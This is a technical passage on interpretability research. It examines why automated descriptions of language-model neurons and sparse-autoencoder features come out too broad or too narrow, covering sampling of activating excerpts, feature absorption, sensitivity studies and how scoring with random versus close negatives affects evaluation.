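Under weak sampling, a researcher picks texts blindly and then checks whether the feature activates on them. If it activates on three texts that both "pet" and "animal" cover, the two descriptions have the same likelihood, even though "animal" covers more texts. Three pets in a row may still be a coincidence, but it comes from which texts the researcher picked and has nothing to do with the feature. Unlike strong sampling, however, weak sampling can also turn up a text about an animal on which the feature is inactive.

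Xu and Tenenbaum also tested whether people notice the difference. In one condition, a teacher pointed to three similar objects and called each a "fep". In the other, the teacher labelled one object and asked the learner to find two more, offering a sticker if both were right. Learners picked similar objects to be safe, and the teacher confirmed their choices. Both groups ended up with nearly the same three labelled objects, but the learners who had chosen for themselves applied the word to a wider range of objects.

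The original samples were small, with 14 adults and 24 children. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank repeated the experiment five times, with 803 participants after exclusions. All five differences were in the same direction, and two were statistically significant. Pooling these results with the original data gave a difference of 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of the original estimate for adults (1.49). In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) likewise found that people followed the size principle more often when they knew that the sampling was strong, but not consistently. These experiments tested people, so they don't show whether a language model that writes descriptions makes the same adjustment.

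A helpful teacher can choose examples that are more informative than random ones. The textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions* describes an experiment in which people had to infer a hidden rectangle from points inside it. Two opposite corners are the most informative points, since they determine the whole rectangle. People who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew tighter rectangles around them than people who didn't. For a pets feature, such a teacher might choose a dog, a parrot and a goldfish.

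### What the strongest excerpts represent

Nobody chose the excerpts in a corpus with the feature in mind, but researchers can get a strong sample from them by running the network on the corpus, discarding the excerpts on which the feature is inactive, and picking at random from the rest. An excerpt's chance of selection is then its frequency divided by the total frequency of activating excerpts, which is also the probability with which Natarajan's model draws it as a positive example.

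The standard procedure instead picks the excerpts with the highest activations. If the 60,000 excerpts used by Bills and colleagues are a random sample of text, the top five are in effect a random sample of the texts whose activation exceeds the sixth highest, roughly one text in 10,000. If a feature is active on 1% of the excerpts, or about 600, the explainer receives fewer than 1% of those, all from the top of the activation range.

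The earlier feature activates strongly on dogs indoors and weakly on dogs elsewhere, so "dog" is correct at a threshold of zero. But all its top excerpts are about dogs indoors, and "dog" covers three times as many sentences as "dog and indoors". A learner that mistakes these excerpts for a random sample of activating inputs will favour the narrower description by 3⁵, or 243 to 1, after five excerpts and by about 10¹⁹ to 1 after 40, so collecting more top excerpts makes the error worse. The narrowest-description rule fails in the same way, and its guarantee applies only to recall among the strongest activations.

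A more careful learner would account for how the excerpts were selected and discount the coincidence that all the dogs are indoors. But it would also lose the evidence against broad descriptions. "Dog", "indoors" and "any sentence" would fit the top excerpts as well as "dog and indoors" does, and the choice among them would depend on the prior. The strongest excerpts can therefore lead to descriptions that are too narrow or too broad, depending on how the explainer assumes they were selected.

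Sampling at random from all nonzero activations fixes this. If all the sentences are equally common, two thirds of the examples would then show dogs outside or nearby, and a sample of five would contain only indoor examples one time in 243. The bound and the size principle apply again, with zero as the threshold. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that descriptions written from the strongest excerpts alone failed on weaker activations.

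Many researchers use quotas instead, such as five excerpts from each quarter of the activation range. If each quarter contains the same number of activating excerpts, the sample is still representative. If the quarters are equal intervals of activation, the sample includes as many of the few strong excerpts as of the many weak ones. This matters little for the narrowest-description rule, which requires every kind of activating input to appear in the sample but doesn't depend on how often each occurs. The size principle does depend on frequency, so the learner would have to give the examples different weights.

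Better sampling can't make up for the limits of the corpus. If the corpus has no texts about wolves, "pet" and "pet or wolf" cover the same texts, so no number of excerpts will favour either description. Duplicates also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Five excerpts of the same software licence are closer to one example than to five, just as the children in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment saw only one example of a fep when the same toy was labelled three times.

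### Adding a background corpus

To apply the size principle, a learner has to know how often inputs fit each description. Positive examples alone don't contain this information, but a background corpus does, even if nobody has recorded where the feature is active in it. Learning from positive examples together with such a corpus is called learning from positive and unlabelled data.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, gave a simple method. In terms of features, some of the activating texts in a corpus are on a list of known positives, while the remaining activating texts are mixed in with the inactive ones. The crucial assumption is that every activating text had the same probability c of getting onto the list. For any text x, it follows that

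P(x is on the list) = c × P(x activates the feature).

The learner estimates the left-hand side by training an ordinary classifier to distinguish listed texts from unlisted ones. Every listed text activates the feature, so the classifier's average output on listed texts left out of training estimates c. Dividing the classifier's output for a new text by c then gives the probability that this text activates the feature.

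The assumption makes absence from the list informative. If the list holds a random 200 of 1,000 activating texts, c is 0.2. Suppose the corpus also contains 20 texts about wolves, and none of them are on the list. If the feature activated on all 20, the probability that none would be listed is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The learner therefore has good evidence that "pet or wolf" is too broad, even though it has seen no negative examples.

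A list of the strongest excerpts violates the assumption, because an activating text's chance of being listed depends on how strongly it activates the feature. If the list contains all the texts about dogs indoors and nothing else, the classifier can learn to recognise listed texts perfectly, and the estimate of c will be close to 1. Using this method, we would then wrongly conclude that texts about dogs elsewhere don't activate the feature, as we did using the size principle.

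The method helps someone who has only a published list of excerpts, provided the list is a random sample of the activating ones. Anyone with access to the network can run the 20 wolf texts through it and observe the activations directly.

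## Errors in descriptions written from activating examples

Researchers who check descriptions against real features find all the errors we would expect from the theory. Some descriptions are too broad or too narrow, some name the wrong property, and some omit exceptions. Others describe a feature's inputs when its effect on the network's output would be much easier to describe.

These errors have two causes. Sometimes a short phrase fits the feature, but the explainer chose a different one, such as "animal" for a pets feature. Better evidence would correct this kind of error. In other cases, no short phrase fits the feature. If a feature activates on most texts about pets but misses a few hundred that have nothing in common, "pet" may be the best label for it, and only a better feature would have a better label. The two causes are hard to tell apart because in both cases the description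 fits the activating excerpts but fails on other texts.

### How often descriptions fail

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* measured the errors in 300 of the descriptions that Bills and colleagues had published for GPT-2 XL neurons. All 300 had scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. To estimate precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence containing each one. To estimate recall, they searched a large corpus for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description.

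Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so about a third of the inputs that a typical description covered didn't activate the neuron, and half of the inputs that activated it fell outside the description. The researchers counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, which is a demanding standard for neurons. A higher threshold might have improved recall, but it could only have lowered precision.

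Parkhamchuk and Payne audited SAE features by hand. They took the first 50 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and generated descriptions with Delphi, EleutherAI's software for automated labelling. They then judged each description by five criteria, such as whether it accounted for most of the feature's activations and had clear boundaries. Nineteen of the 50 failed:

| Fault | Features | Example |
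|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern of paragraph breaks |
| Effect on output not recognised | 7 | A feature that anticipates words about applications |
| False | 2 | "Short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words about weekdays and times in event announcements |

The sample is small, so the 38% failure rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 52%, and the rate for each group of seven has an interval of about 7% to 26%. The audit also covers only one layer of one SAE and relies on the researchers' own judgement. Parkhamchuk and Payne don't report how many of the first seven descriptions were too broad and how many were too narrow.

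They also observed that a feature's strongest activations often look clean, while the weaker ones, which make up over 98% of all activations, look different and much noisier. An explainer that reads only the strongest excerpts therefore describes less than 2% of the feature's activations. Its description may be correct at a high threshold even if no short description is correct at a threshold of zero.

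### Too broad and too narrow

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates on the expression "under someone's belt" and is described as "belt", a description that fits every activating excerpt.

Their evaluation method includes two measures that help separate the causes of error. Clarity, also used in the tests of semantic regexes, is high if texts written to fit the description activate the feature. Purity measures, roughly, whether texts that strongly activate the feature fit the description. The description "belt" has high purity because the activating texts mention belts, but low clarity because texts about leather belts don't activate the feature. A description of a polysemantic feature's main meaning can have high clarity but low purity, because texts about that meaning activate the feature but so do many unrelated texts. Low purity doesn't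 prove that a feature is polysemantic, since a description that is too narrow for a feature with a single meaning also lowers it.

Puri and colleagues applied these measures to 1,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. They found a cluster of features with low clarity but moderate to high purity. The descriptions of these features were close to the right concept but not precise enough to produce activating texts. On average, SAE features had higher purity than the model's own neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67), which suggests that they are harder to describe precisely.

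More activating excerpts helped only a little. When Puri and colleagues gave the explainer 50 excerpts per SAE feature instead of 5, clarity rose from 0.56 to 0.60 and purity from 0.67 to 0.71. We would expect such small gains if many of the descriptions were too broad. Clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when they moved from an SAE with about 16,000 features to one with about 65,000. They suggest that a larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, which makes each one harder to put into words.

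Some descriptions are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the descriptions by Bills and colleagues contain "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also quotes "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron being described doesn't activate on question marks, it is unclear whether the description is wrong.

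Other descriptions are too narrow. One neuron's description was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote sentences that fit it, such as one about a pandemic with a "negligible" impact on the economy, and then replaced each adjective with its opposite, such as "drastic". The neuron activated about as strongly on the opposites. A short description, "the size of a change", would cover both groups, so this looks like a poor description of a fairly clean neuron. Delphi described one of the features in the audit as the phrase "so far", but the feature also activates on "thus far" and "to date".

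The researchers examined 100 of the GPT-2 XL descriptions that missed activating inputs, and at least six had missed antonyms. Most of the others missed inputs that were unrelated to the description but related to each other. Those neurons are polysemantic, so a correct description would have to list several unrelated meanings.

### The wrong shared property

Activating excerpts usually have several properties in common, and the explainer may pick one that merely occurs alongside the trigger. GPT-4 described one GPT-2 XL neuron as responding to "days of the week". The neuron also activates on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow the word "on", and it is inactive on days that don't follow "on". An excerpt with "on Facebook" would have shown that the description is too narrow, but only an inactive example such as "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery shopping" could have shown that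 it is also too broad.

One feature in the audit has the opposite error. Delphi described it as responding to the preposition "on", but Parkhamchuk and Payne found that it responds to nouns about television. Phrases like "on TV" fit both descriptions.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, report a feature that picks out Italian items in a classification task almost perfectly (it scores 0.989, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The feature's automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", but "Italian" would have been a short and much better one. The explainer may have seen Italian surnames in lists of references, though Kantamneni and colleagues don't investigate how the error arose.

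The way an SAE is trained sometimes contributes to these errors. Language models that reason step by step often use words such as "Wait" and "But", so features that are more active on reasoning may be responding to these words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests this by inserting a few such words into text that contains no reasoning. It concludes that SAEs can be biased towards simple cues that accompany reasoning, because representing the simple part of a combined signal incurs less of the penalty on active features. "Reasoning" is then a poor description of a feature that may cleanly detect certain words.

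#### Meanings that change with the corpus

Different properties occur together in different corpora, so the same feature can seem to mean different things depending on the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), two years before language models began writing the descriptions. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four corpora through BERT, an early language model from Google, and read the ten sentences that activated each selected neuron most strongly.

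The Quora sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer were questions about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described historical events, and the top sentences from a collection of novels were about people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these corpora would have written a clear and confident description of the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora they used.

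The study also looked at random directions in the network's internal space, which nobody would expect to represent a concept. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of the 33 sets of top sentences for random directions, compared with 80% of the 25 sets for neurons and 14% of the 29 sets of random sentences. These samples are small, but the difference from random sentences is large.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by the geometry of BERT's internal space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest in any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so the farthest sentences in one corpus differ from those in another. A shared pattern among the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly is therefore weak evidence that the feature is clean. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing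 every interpretation on several corpora.

The patterns from different corpora may not be equally good descriptions. The top activations from two corpora fell in overlapping ranges in only 38% of comparisons. In the rest, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. Some of the patterns would disappear if the same activation threshold were used for all the corpora.

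### Effects on output

Some features in a language model are easier to describe by the next tokens they promote than by the text that precedes those tokens. For example, the feature in the audit that promotes words about applications can activate on any text that might continue with such a word, and these texts may look very different from one another. An explainer that looks for a common property in the words of these texts can easily pick an accidental one.

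Features like this may still be clean. "Texts likely to continue with a word about applications" is a short description of the activating inputs, but the explainer is unlikely to produce it without a list of the tokens the feature promotes, which Delphi doesn't provide. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined were of this type. All the automated methods they tried described these features wrongly, including one they built after the audit, an agent that could inspect effects on output.

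Whether such a description is wrong depends partly on its purpose. In the applications example, a scorer predicted the activations better from Delphi's account of the input than from a human expert's account of the output. Delphi's description was useful for predicting when the feature activates, but it did not identify what the activation does.

### Exceptions and feature absorption

Kantamneni and colleagues also found a feature described as "mentions of living rooms". It scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English text, but only 0.64 when they translated the texts into French. When they tested translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. "The English phrase 'living room'" would be a short and more accurate description, but activating excerpts that are all in English don't show the explainer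 that the language matters.

Other exceptions are harder to anticipate because they come from the SAE's other features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that activates on tokens beginning with S but not on "short", even though the network can spell the word. Another feature in the same SAE activates on "short" instead. Chanin and colleagues named this "feature absorption".

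Absorption results from the way SAEs are trained. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short". To reconstruct the network's state at "short", the SAE has to produce s + t, which it can do in two ways:

- Activate a feature with direction s and another with direction t.
- Activate a single feature with direction s + t and leave the "starts with S" feature inactive.

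The two reconstructions are equally accurate, but the second needs only one active feature. Training penalises active features, so it favours the second, and the general feature is inactive whenever the specific one is active.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small artificial setting with four known features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When they changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the SAE learned one feature for "0 without 1" and another whose direction combined 0 and 1. The other two known features were unaffected.

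They also confirmed that the "short" feature in the real SAE carries the information about the first letter. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off its SAE features one at a time. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S", switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

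"A is for Absorption" measures absorption more widely by training a simple classifier to recognise each first letter from the network's internal state. The measure counts tokens that the classifier recognises but every feature for the letter misses, and on which a single other feature supplies the information. Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure excludes cases in which the general feature is only weakened or several features share the absorption.

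As with "any surname except Smith", no positive example can show the exception. An excerpt might contain an unmarked "short" next to an activating word, but an explainer could easily overlook it.

If "short" were the only exception, "words that begin with S, except 'short'" would still be a brief description. But exceptions can accumulate, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that features affected by absorption can come to cover fewer and fewer cases. No brief description fits a feature with hundreds of exceptions, each determined by the other features in the dictionary.

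#### Attempts to reduce absorption

Researchers have since tried to reduce absorption by changing how SAEs are trained. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the patterns of words that occur together in the training text, and reports less absorption on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to penalising active features separately for each input during training. It adds a term that encourages the SAE to use the same features consistently across inputs, and reports less absorption with no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

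Other work asks when absorption should occur. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the term for a related outcome, in which an SAE represents several specific concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, only by their shared direction, "fruit". Suppose k of these concepts are present, the distinctive part of each has size α, and each active feature costs λ. Using only the shared direction loses kα² in accuracy but saves the cost of k − 1 active features, so it is cheaper when λ exceeds

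α²k / (k − 1).

With two concepts and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5.

However, trained SAEs don't necessarily find the optimal solution. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) trained SAEs 200 times on artificial data with known features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered all the features or merged them as the theory predicts. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the features are clean, and a theory of the optimal solution may not predict the gaps in real features.

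### Features that miss similar texts

Absorption is one reason why a feature may be silent on inputs that seem to belong with its activating examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure such failures whatever their cause. A feature's sensitivity is how often it activates on new texts that resemble its activating examples. They measure it in four steps:

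1. Collect 15 activating excerpts for the feature, ten of them the strongest and five sampled with a preference for higher activations.
2. Show these to a language model and have it write ten similar texts.
3. Run the new texts through the network and the SAE.
4. Calculate the share of new texts that activate the feature.

The procedure doesn't use a description, so a bad description can't lower the result. In preliminary tests, adding automatic descriptions to the excerpts in the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions sometimes being too general and imprecise.

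In an SAE with a million features for Gemma-2-2B, most of the features tested had high sensitivity. But a high score on a standard test of interpretability didn't rule out poor sensitivity. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new texts and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth.

Tian and colleagues checked whether the language model had written unsuitable texts. They showed human raters 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with real activating excerpts and texts written for other features. The raters didn't know which was which. They judged 79% of the failed texts to be indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real activating excerpts, and judged only one failed text to be unrelated.

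This is good evidence that people couldn't have predicted the failures from the examples. It is weaker evidence that no short description fits the feature, because the raters, like an explainer, saw only positive examples. Suppose a feature activates on tokens that end in "u", but the language model and the raters both think the pattern is "short substrings". The new texts would look right to the raters but fail to activate the feature, even though a short description fits it. Low sensitivity therefore shows that the obvious description is wrong, but a less obvious one may still be right.

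Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000. These averages exclude features that activated too rarely to supply 15 excerpts and features that often stopped activating when the researchers shortened the excerpts. The exclusions removed 51% of features from the narrower SAEs and 79% from the widest, so the averages describe only the more common and simpler features. Sensitivity also fell with width in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to avoid the problems of wide SAEs.

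Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, looked for the cause in TopK SAEs, which score every feature on each input and let only the k highest-scoring features become active. They paraphrased texts and measured how often a feature that was active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. In SAEs for GPT-2, features active on at least half of the inputs almost always stayed active, but "rare" features, which they define as active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, often didn't.

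To test whether width or k was responsible, they trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing the width changed it by only about two percentage points. Tian and colleagues instead found that wider SAEs had lower sensitivity and that sensitivity rose with the number of active features. The two studies used different kinds of test text, and Tian and colleagues averaged over all the features they tested, but neither study resolves the disagreement.

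Huang and colleagues trace the losses to competition between features. With a large k, many features score just above or just below the cutoff, so a slight change of wording can reorder them. Among the active features closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with under 1% of those farthest from it. One feature that had just made the cutoff at rank 128 fell to rank 155, although the paraphrase kept the sentence's meaning. A description of the text's content can't express an exception like this, because whether the feature makes the cutoff depends on the other features' scores. Some losses may be legitimate, however, since a feature that tracks particular words should stop activating when a paraphrase removes them.

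Huang and colleagues then added a training term that keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors after the text is paraphrased. On texts they hadn't used to develop the method, this raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555. Sensitivity rose by only 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B.

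## Scoring a description and detecting one that is too broad

Researchers who label millions of features can't read every description, so they rely on scores to flag the bad ones. A score compares the description with the feature's activations on a set of test texts. It can show that a description is too broad only if the set includes texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature, and many common tests include almost no such texts.

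### Predicting activations from a description

The original method, simulation, scores a description by the correlation between the activations that the scorer predicts at each token and the real ones. EleutherAI pointed out in 2024 that this rewards recall more than precision. For a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a scorer that predicts activity at every "stop" can still get a high correlation. EleutherAI also estimated that scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost $4,700 by simulation, compared with $125 by either of two simpler tests, detection and fuzzing.

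In detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts and identifies which ones activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 activating excerpts from across the activation range and 20 random inactive ones, shown five at a time. Fuzzing works on single tokens. Every excerpt activates the feature, but some have the active tokens marked and others have random tokens marked. The scorer identifies which excerpts are marked correctly. The average of the two scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61.

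Paulo and colleagues argue that detection measures precision as well as recall, because it includes inactive excerpts. But it can measure precision only if some of those excerpts fit the description. For example, the description "the word 'pitch'" is too broad for the feature that activates on "pitch" in texts about baseball, but it does well in both fuzzing and detection. In fuzzing, every excerpt comes from an activating text, so "pitch" is usually the active token. In detection, a random inactive excerpt seldom contains "pitch". Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing the two scores, since a description that names the right tokens but not the right contexts should do worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common. For a rare word, the difference may be too small to notice.

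Paulo and colleagues also introduced two tests that need less computation. One measures whether a language model predicts activating texts better when given the description, and the other converts the description and the texts into lists of numbers and compares them. Both still depend on which inactive texts the researcher supplies.

Yes-or-no tests also ignore how strongly a feature activates. If a feature has an activation of 8 on dogs indoors and 2 on dogs elsewhere, a detection test with a threshold of zero would treat "dogs, especially indoors" and "dogs, especially outdoors" as equally good descriptions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) isolates this problem with 80 artificial features, each with two candidate descriptions that cover the same inputs but differ on which inputs activate the feature more strongly. At picking the correct description, the paper's own scoring rule, DAME,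 scored 0.42 higher than binary detection and 0.76 higher than an adaptation of fuzzing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Recall, precision and overlap

Let A be the set of inputs that activate the feature and C the set that the description covers. Then

recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|

precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|

overlap = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|.

Overlap, also called intersection over union or IoU, is 1 only if the two sets are identical. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), has the same property. For the pets feature and the six animal pictures of Oikarinen and colleagues, the scores are:

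| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Recall can't separate "pet" from "animal", and precision can't separate "pet" from "cat". Overlap and F1 put "pet" first.

Oikarinen and colleagues show that one of the most common ways to check a description measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that the description covers. Researchers show people the inputs with the highest activations and ask whether the description fits them. Inactive inputs cannot affect the result.

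### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this observation into a test of the scores themselves. They start with a correct description, represented as a list of the inputs it covers, and damage it in one of two ways:

- **Missing labels.** Remove each covered input from the list with a probability of one half, which makes the description too narrow.
- **Extra labels.** Add random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which makes the description too broad.

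A useful score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues count a fall only if it exceeds 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passes if it falls for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the test. They tested 18 scores on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. Five passed: correlation, cosine similarity (a relative of correlation that doesn't subtract the averages), overlap, F1 and AUPRC, which summarises precision at every level of recall. The table gives results for real neurons, including some of the scores that failed.

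| Score | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| Overlap | 94% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on active and inactive inputs. AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a random active input gets a higher prediction than a random inactive one.

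Adding labels to random pictures only crudely imitates a description that is too broad, since "animal" covers bears and monkeys rather than arbitrary pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results.

Most of the failures come from rare features. Suppose a description is perfect and the feature activates on a share f of all inputs. Doubling the description's coverage then has these effects:

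- Recall doesn't change.
- Accuracy falls by f.
- Balanced accuracy falls by f / (2(1 − f)).
- Precision and overlap both fall by one half.

With f = 0.001, balanced accuracy falls by 0.0005, although half of the inputs the description now covers do not activate the feature. If the feature activated on a fifth of all inputs, balanced accuracy would fall by 0.125. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise found that every score except recall passed the extra-labels test for simulated neurons that activate on more than 10% of inputs.

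Correlation appears in the table twice because the result depends on the sample. It passes on a uniform sample but fails on a top-and-random sample, in which half of the inputs are among the most strongly activating and the rest are random. Bills and colleagues used top-and-random samples for simulation. Paulo and colleagues explain that these samples save money, because a uniform sample of practical size would contain hardly any activating texts. But including so many strong activations makes the score behave like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons that had scored at least 0.8 did so poorly when *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* measured their precision and recall separately.

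The choice of sample mattered as much in a second experiment, which used neurons whose correct description is known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a description and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Correlation achieved 0.88 on a uniform sample, the best result, but 0.66 on a top-and-random sample, slightly below plain recall at 0.67.

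### Rare features and random negatives

Suppose a feature activates on 1 text in 1,000, and a description fits 1 text in 100, including all the activating ones. Then only 1 in 10 texts that fit the description activates the feature, so the description's precision is 10%.

Now suppose a researcher tests the description on equal numbers of activating texts and random inactive ones, using a scorer that applies it perfectly. The scorer gets all the activating texts right. The description covers 9,000 of the 999,000 inactive texts, or 0.9%, so the scorer gets about 99.1% of the inactive texts in the test right. Its overall accuracy is about 99.5%.

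A better formula doesn't help if the sample stays the same. The table shows four scores for this description on three kinds of sample. The last column applies if the researcher has found inactive texts that all fit the description.

| Score | All texts in natural proportions | Half active, half random inactive | Half active, half close negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
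| Precision | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Overlap | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.996 | 0.67 |

Overlap and F1 passed both sanity checks, but on a balanced sample with random negatives they are as misleading as accuracy. Correlation rises in the same way, from 0.31 in natural proportions to 0.99 on the balanced sample.

In principle, a researcher can correct for the sample. If r is the description's recall, q the share of inactive texts that it covers, and f the share of all texts that activate the feature, then

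precision = rf / (rf + q(1 − f)).

With r = 1, q = 0.009 and f = 0.001, the formula gives 10% again. But q is hard to measure. About 83% of the time, a sample of twenty random negatives, the number EleutherAI used, would include no text that fits the description, and the researcher would estimate q as zero and precision as 100%. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how much scores vary with choices in the labelling pipeline, uses ten random negatives per feature, which would miss the error 91% of the time. The test needs about 330 random negatives for a 95% chance of including at least one text that exposes the error. For a description with a precision of 50%, it would need about 3,000.

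With a larger sample, the scorer's errors become a problem. If the scorer wrongly judges that 1% of inactive texts fit, even a perfect description of this feature will appear to have a precision of only 9%. Language models make more errors than that. Puri and colleagues had several models rate whether texts express a concept and compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. On texts that GPT-4o considered unrelated to the concept, the smaller GPT-4o mini agreed 93% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B agreed 82% of the time. Some of the disagreements were ratings of "partially expressed", which their method discards. With error rates like these, a test with active and inactive texts in their natural proportions would mostly measure the scorer's mistakes.

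### Scores on close negatives

A close negative is much more likely than a random one to fit a description that is too broad, so a small test can reveal the fault. In the example, the description's accuracy is 99.5% with random negatives and 50% with negatives that all fit it. If only half of the close negatives fit, the accuracy is 75%. Precision in the corpus is 10%, and none of these figures estimates it, because the researcher decides how many close negatives to include and how close they are. Scores on close negatives are useful for comparing descriptions on the same test, but they aren't comparable between studies that choose their negatives differently.

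Ma and colleagues use text similarity to find close negative sentences for SAE features. These sentences refute automatic descriptions more effectively than earlier tests did, and they expose biases in existing labelling methods, whose descriptions tend to be too broad and to overlook polysemanticity. A test with random negatives does little to penalize either weakness, because a very general phrase can cover every meaning of a polysemantic feature and still exclude almost all random text.

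Ma and colleagues also replace the explainer's free-form phrase with a structured description made up of components, which a tree-based explainer refines over repeated rounds. Both changes improved the descriptions. Descriptions with separate parts are generally easier to revise, because a counterexample may count against only one part. If a feature supposedly activates on "river names, or legal terms" but stays inactive on a sentence that mentions a contract, the researcher can narrow "legal terms" and keep "river names" unchanged.

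#### Negatives from neighbouring features

An SAE offers another way to find close negatives, because features with similar directions often respond to related texts. In 2024, EleutherAI proposed testing a description on texts that activate a neighbouring feature. It put its first results in an appendix because the method didn't fully account for features that activate together.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* applies the idea to eight language models, using as close negatives only texts on which the neighbour is active and the feature is not. For each model, Qwen2.5-32B wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features, and Mistral-Small-24B used them to judge new excerpts. The test included up to 50 activating excerpts, 50 random inactive ones and 50 close negatives per feature. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance.

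| Model | Random negatives | Close negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Close negatives lowered the score for every model, removing about 40% of the margin above chance on average. When the two language models swapped roles, close negatives again lowered every model's score, and the average fell from 0.76 to 0.68.

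The choice of negatives also affected which model's features looked easier to describe. With random negatives, descriptions of Gemma-2-9B's features scored 0.08 higher than descriptions of GPT-2's, but with close negatives the two were level. The same happened when Mistral wrote the descriptions.

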